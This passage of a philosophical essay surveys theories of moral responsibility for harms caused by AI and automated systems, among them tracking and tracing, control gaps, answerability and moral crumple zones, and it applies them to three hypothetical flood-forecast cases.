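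Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar case, in which three people independently pour a substance into a lake and any two of the amounts are enough to poison it. They think all three are responsible, and suggest a weaker condition, that there is at least one possible situation in which it makes a difference whether the person acts. Each gauge-keeper satisfies this condition, because her report would have set off the alarm if exactly one of the others had been awake. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the condition may be too weak, and it probably is. A baker would also satisfy it, because there is some possible situation in which telephoning the mayor about a bad dream would have saved the town. The right condition presumably lies between the two, but they don't claim to have found it.

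### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account of action to machines. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. People have meaningful control over the system only if it satisfies two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good behavior so far is not enough to show that it does. Researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, and it got the answers right by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask what the system would do if the facts were different, a test they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

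Tracking also depends on what people know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than is in the tank. A crew that knows this can fly safely with it, but a new crew may run out of fuel if nobody has told them. Likewise, a mayor who knows about a fault in a flood model can still use the model safely.

Philosophers of responsibility often illustrate the idea behind the tracing condition with a drunk driver. He can't respond properly to the road when he crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. For a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses it understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects.

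Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a system for avoiding collisions. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system and have no time to find out how good it is. The pilot should therefore check before he flies that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If he neglects this and cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he skipped the check. If he did check but a mechanic or designer had let him down, they are responsible. Similarly, when a mayor takes office, she should ask which floods the model tends to miss and how long an evacuation takes, because it is too late to ask once the water is rising.

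Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the defenders of the "wider loop" that nobody has to stand next to the machine when it acts, but they doubt that current military procedures are sufficient. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon's software and whether her staff could deactivate it in time, and the procedures can't guarantee that she is able to make these judgments.

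A serious weakness of the tracing condition is that it requires someone to understand the machine but not to have power over it. Suppose an engineer knows exactly how a weapon is likely to fail, warns her employer and loses the argument. She understands what the weapon can do and that people will be angry with her, so it satisfies the tracing condition, although she could neither stop it nor influence how anyone used it. A company could therefore meet the condition by employing someone like her to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do write that tracing should ensure that there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes, but their definition would have to include this capability to ensure that.

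### Did the commander have control after all?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. For example, a commander who deploys a weapon could have chosen not to. Himmelreich therefore rejects the claim that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

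This works well for the commander whose weapon had a 91% chance of attacking a tractor, since she can hardly say that the attack was beyond her control. It works less well for a commander who chose limits that reduced the chance to 1%. If the weapon kills a farmer anyway, his death still depended on her order, so Himmelreich can say that she is responsible for it. But if the mission justified a risk that small, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

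Himmelreich also defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote this definition and object to the comparison with an ordinary adult, because such a machine is more like a small child. Nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler breaks a vase, though we might blame an adult who left it within reach.

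### Indirect blame and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the idea of a responsibility gap, which would require blame to be both fitting and impossible. They argue that fitting blame is always possible, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible to do it.

The argument is valid, but a defender of gaps can question whether having a reason to do something always implies that it can be done. A creditor has a claim against a bankrupt man who can't pay. If a weapon kills a farmer, perhaps the family likewise has a claim that somebody answer for the death, even if nobody can rightly be held responsible.

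Their explanation of why people see gaps is more convincing. When something terrible happens by accident, people are sometimes too quick to conclude that somebody deserves blame. They also overlook those who are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or an organization does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a factory machine injures a worker because the safety officers and facility managers never put some crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, since those measures were not their job, and the blame passes to the managers and safety officers.

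This also answers the worry that companies could use their machines to avoid responsibility. If people deliberately set up a machine so that nobody will be directly responsible for what it does, they are to blame for setting it up that way.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real wrong in such cases is the machine's control gap, which exposes others to an unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Both cause harm, but only the drunk driver had less control than he should have had. A machine can have a control gap for years before it hurts anyone, and its enablers are to blame throughout that time for failing to close it. If the machine then causes an accident, they are indirectly to blame for that too.

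Enablers can close a control gap by giving the machine, or the people who work with it, more control, or by reducing how much control is needed. Engineers can surround the machine with safety barriers, and regulators can restrict where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A town can similarly give its mayor overall control, even if the flood model becomes no more reliable.

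Under this account, it is clear who is responsible when somebody has been careless. If everyone took proper care and the risk was acceptable, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the harm an accident and blame nobody. Matthias also accepted that nobody is to blame in such cases. In his example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Matthias and his critics disagree about whether a learning machine's errors are also accidents of this kind.

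### Many people who have to answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, and he proposes a sufficient condition for it. A person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did everything that obligation demanded.

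He takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to shrug and call it bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if only that he did his best and failed. He may also owe them an apology. But he can avoid blame by showing that he took due care, which distinguishes answerability from strict liability in law.

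Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote the software, which speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a short gap in fog for clear weather. Dan owns the car and has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, as must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Even someone who contributed very little has some obligation to answer, though it may be weaker.

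Kiener admits that this abundance creates a dilemma. Holding everyone responsible is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that a suitably placed person voluntarily take responsibility, which permits others to turn to her without treating her unjustly.

Readers who expected an account of blame may feel that Kiener has changed the subject. He replies that blame is still appropriate if an inquiry finds that somebody was at fault. If it finds no fault, he asks what blame would add once everyone involved has given the victims an answer. This is a good question, but the quality of the answers matters a great deal. If forty contributors each write to the parents of a dead child to explain that they did their own small part correctly, the parents may understand the accident no better than before.

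### Responsibility before control

Van de Poel and Sand keep the link between blame and control, but they show that other kinds of responsibility require less control. To demand that someone account for an event, we need only a reasonable suspicion that they had control over it. If a man suddenly slaps the woman he is talking to, she is right to ask him why, even if he turns out to have a condition that causes seizures and so is not to blame.

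A person can even take responsibility for a future outcome before having control over it. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or road design. Nobody could reasonably assign her the task of making the streets safe, but if the city does nothing, she may take it on, organize her neighbours and perhaps run for the city council. This is reasonable if she has good grounds to believe that she can find a way to improve the situation and can gain control over the steps it requires. In the river town, a mayor who learns that the forecast is her only information can take responsibility for changing that. She can buy a gauge and pay somebody to read it, which gives her more control.

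Such commitments are usually praiseworthy rather than obligatory. Van de Poel and Sand think they can become obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has an unusual ability to solve it, and her connection to it. A mayor scores highly on all three. They also warn that new responsibilities may compete with old ones. For example, the money for the gauge might have to come from the fire brigade's budget.

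They add that a superior can give somebody a task she has no means of carrying out, but this makes her morally responsible only if she accepts the task voluntarily. An organization therefore does not make an employee morally responsible for a program's errors merely by writing in her contract that she "oversees" it.

### The moral crumple zone

Organizations often try to hold the nearest human operator responsible when a complex automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the result after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator may absorb the blame for a failure she could barely influence, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

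One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but also that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions. Although the operators were running the controls, they lacked the information they needed to control the outcome.

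Frank Flemisch and colleagues argue in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (2012) that a person's responsibility should not exceed either her ability or her authority. A nurse may be able to see that a dose is wrong but have no authority to change it. A new hospital director who knows nothing about medicine lacks the ability to judge the dose, even with the authority to change it.

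The analyst described earlier has time to check only 5% of the targets that a program proposes. If her orders allow her to reject the rest, she is to blame for approving them without checking them. If her superiors would dismiss her for rejecting them, she has very little real authority, and most of the blame belongs to the people who set the pace.

The rule limits what people must answer for at a given moment, but it doesn't excuse them for having made themselves powerless earlier. Suppose a mayor sells the town's gauge and later pleads that she had no independent information. Tracing applies to her as it does to the drunk driver, because she had both ability and authority on the day she sold the gauge.

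### Whom do people actually blame?

Experiments suggest that members of the public often blame the operator. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore react too weakly to faulty automation.

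Niek Beckers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined cases that come even closer to a moral crumple zone. Their participants judged crashes of partly automated cars in which the driver had to take over suddenly when the automation failed. They recognized that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Participants seem to have thought that the driver should be responsible for the car regardless of how little the driver could do, which conflicts with the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

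People can also be blamed for departing from a machine's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care more favorably than one who rejected it. But a doctor who rejected unusual advice, and so gave standard care, got no similar protection.

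All three experiments used imaginary cases, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and experts before they decide. The results also show what people think, which doesn't settle who deserves blame. But officials who expect the public to blame them in this way may become more afraid to overrule a machine, and the public would then have weakened the control it holds them responsible for.

### Three floods and three verdicts

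The theories are easiest to compare on cases that differ only in who controlled what. In the first case, the mayor of the river town has two days' notice, her own river gauge and full authority. The model wrongly forecasts that the river will stay below the top of the levee. Her gauge already shows more water than the model predicted for the next day, but an evacuation is expensive and she relies on the forecast, so she does not order one and three people drown.

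In the second, the law requires the mayor upstream to evacuate whenever the forecast crest is higher than the levee. The model wrongly forecasts such a crest. She can see that the river is falling, but she signs the order, and a hospital patient dies in the ambulance.

In the third case, the model gives no warning on an ordinary rainy night. The mayor has the power to evacuate the town but no reason to think of it. The river comes over the levee at four in the morning, and people drown in their homes.

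| | The mayor | The engineers | The legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She ignores her own gauge** | To blame for leaving people at home | To blame for the forecast if they were careless | Not to blame |
| **The law makes her follow a false alarm** | Not to blame, but must explain the order | To blame if they were careless or concealed how often the model gives false alarms | To blame if it made forecasts binding without asking how often they are wrong |
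| **The model misses the flood** | To blame only if she had earlier reason to have the river watched | To blame if they left the risk of missed floods unacceptably high | To blame if it gave nobody the duty or the money to watch the river |

The first case counts heavily against the assumption that responsibility requires direct control. If it did, the mayor would be blameless, because she could do nothing about the model. Yet she had time, evidence and authority, and an order from her would have saved three lives. She can be blamed under all the other theories.

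The mayor would be no less responsible if the engineers had been careless. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person gets less when more people share it. The engineers would be to blame for a bad forecast, and the mayor for acting on it when her own evidence contradicted it. If the engineers had been careful, Kiener would still have them explain the error to the families. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would blame the engineers only if the model had exposed the town to an unacceptable risk.

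The second case is awkward for Fischer and Ravizza. The mayor acted on her own reasons, and if she had refused to sign, the patient would have stayed in bed. She therefore seems to have had guidance control over the evacuation that killed him. Her legal duty protects her from blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count an overriding obligation as a justification, and obeying an evacuation law can be such an obligation, because if every mayor defied the forecasts she distrusted, some would defy correct ones. But her justification covers only what the law required. If she was free to let the hospital move its weakest patients to an upper floor and never considered it, she is to blame for that failure.

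The tracing condition gives an odd result here. The engineers may understand perfectly how often the model gives false alarms and what happens to frail patients in an evacuation, but the legislators decided that mayors must obey the model, perhaps without understanding it at all. The legislature deserves most of the blame, because it could have asked the engineers, whereas the engineers could not have changed the law. The legislature could also have let mayors depart from a forecast when they had evidence against it. The public is likely to blame the mayor, whose name is on the order.

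The theories disagree most about the third case. Suppose first that somebody was careless. The engineers knew how many floods the model missed and could have set it to warn at a lower water level. If they kept the old level without telling the towns about the missed floods, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can blame them for the control gap, and indirectly for the deaths. If they did tell the towns and the mayor ignored their letter, much of the blame moves to her, because she could have paid somebody to watch the river.

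Now suppose that everyone took proper care and the flood was of a kind nobody had seen before. The engineers had chosen a sensible warning level, and the mayor had asked the right questions. Matthias would probably see a responsibility gap if the model went on learning in use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would see an accident. Kiener would say that the engineers must answer to the families although they did nothing wrong. The mayor would be a harder case for him, because his condition requires her to have caused the harm, and he leaves aside how it applies to people who failed to act. Van de Poel and Sand can say that the families may still demand an account from her, because she was in charge and it is reasonable to suspect that she could have done something. She can clear herself by explaining why she couldn't.

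They disagree because they differ on whether the deaths call for blame at all. After an earthquake, survivors may be angry and still accept that nobody deserves their anger. A missed flood differs a little because people chose to rely on the model, and the town may have saved money by not replacing the lock-keeper who used to judge the river by eye. That alone doesn't make anyone blameworthy, but it gives those who benefited a reason to share the loss. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Van de Poel and Sand note that some philosophers think causing a harm can be enough to create a duty to repair it. So the families might have a fair claim to compensation from the state even if an inquiry finds nobody to blame.
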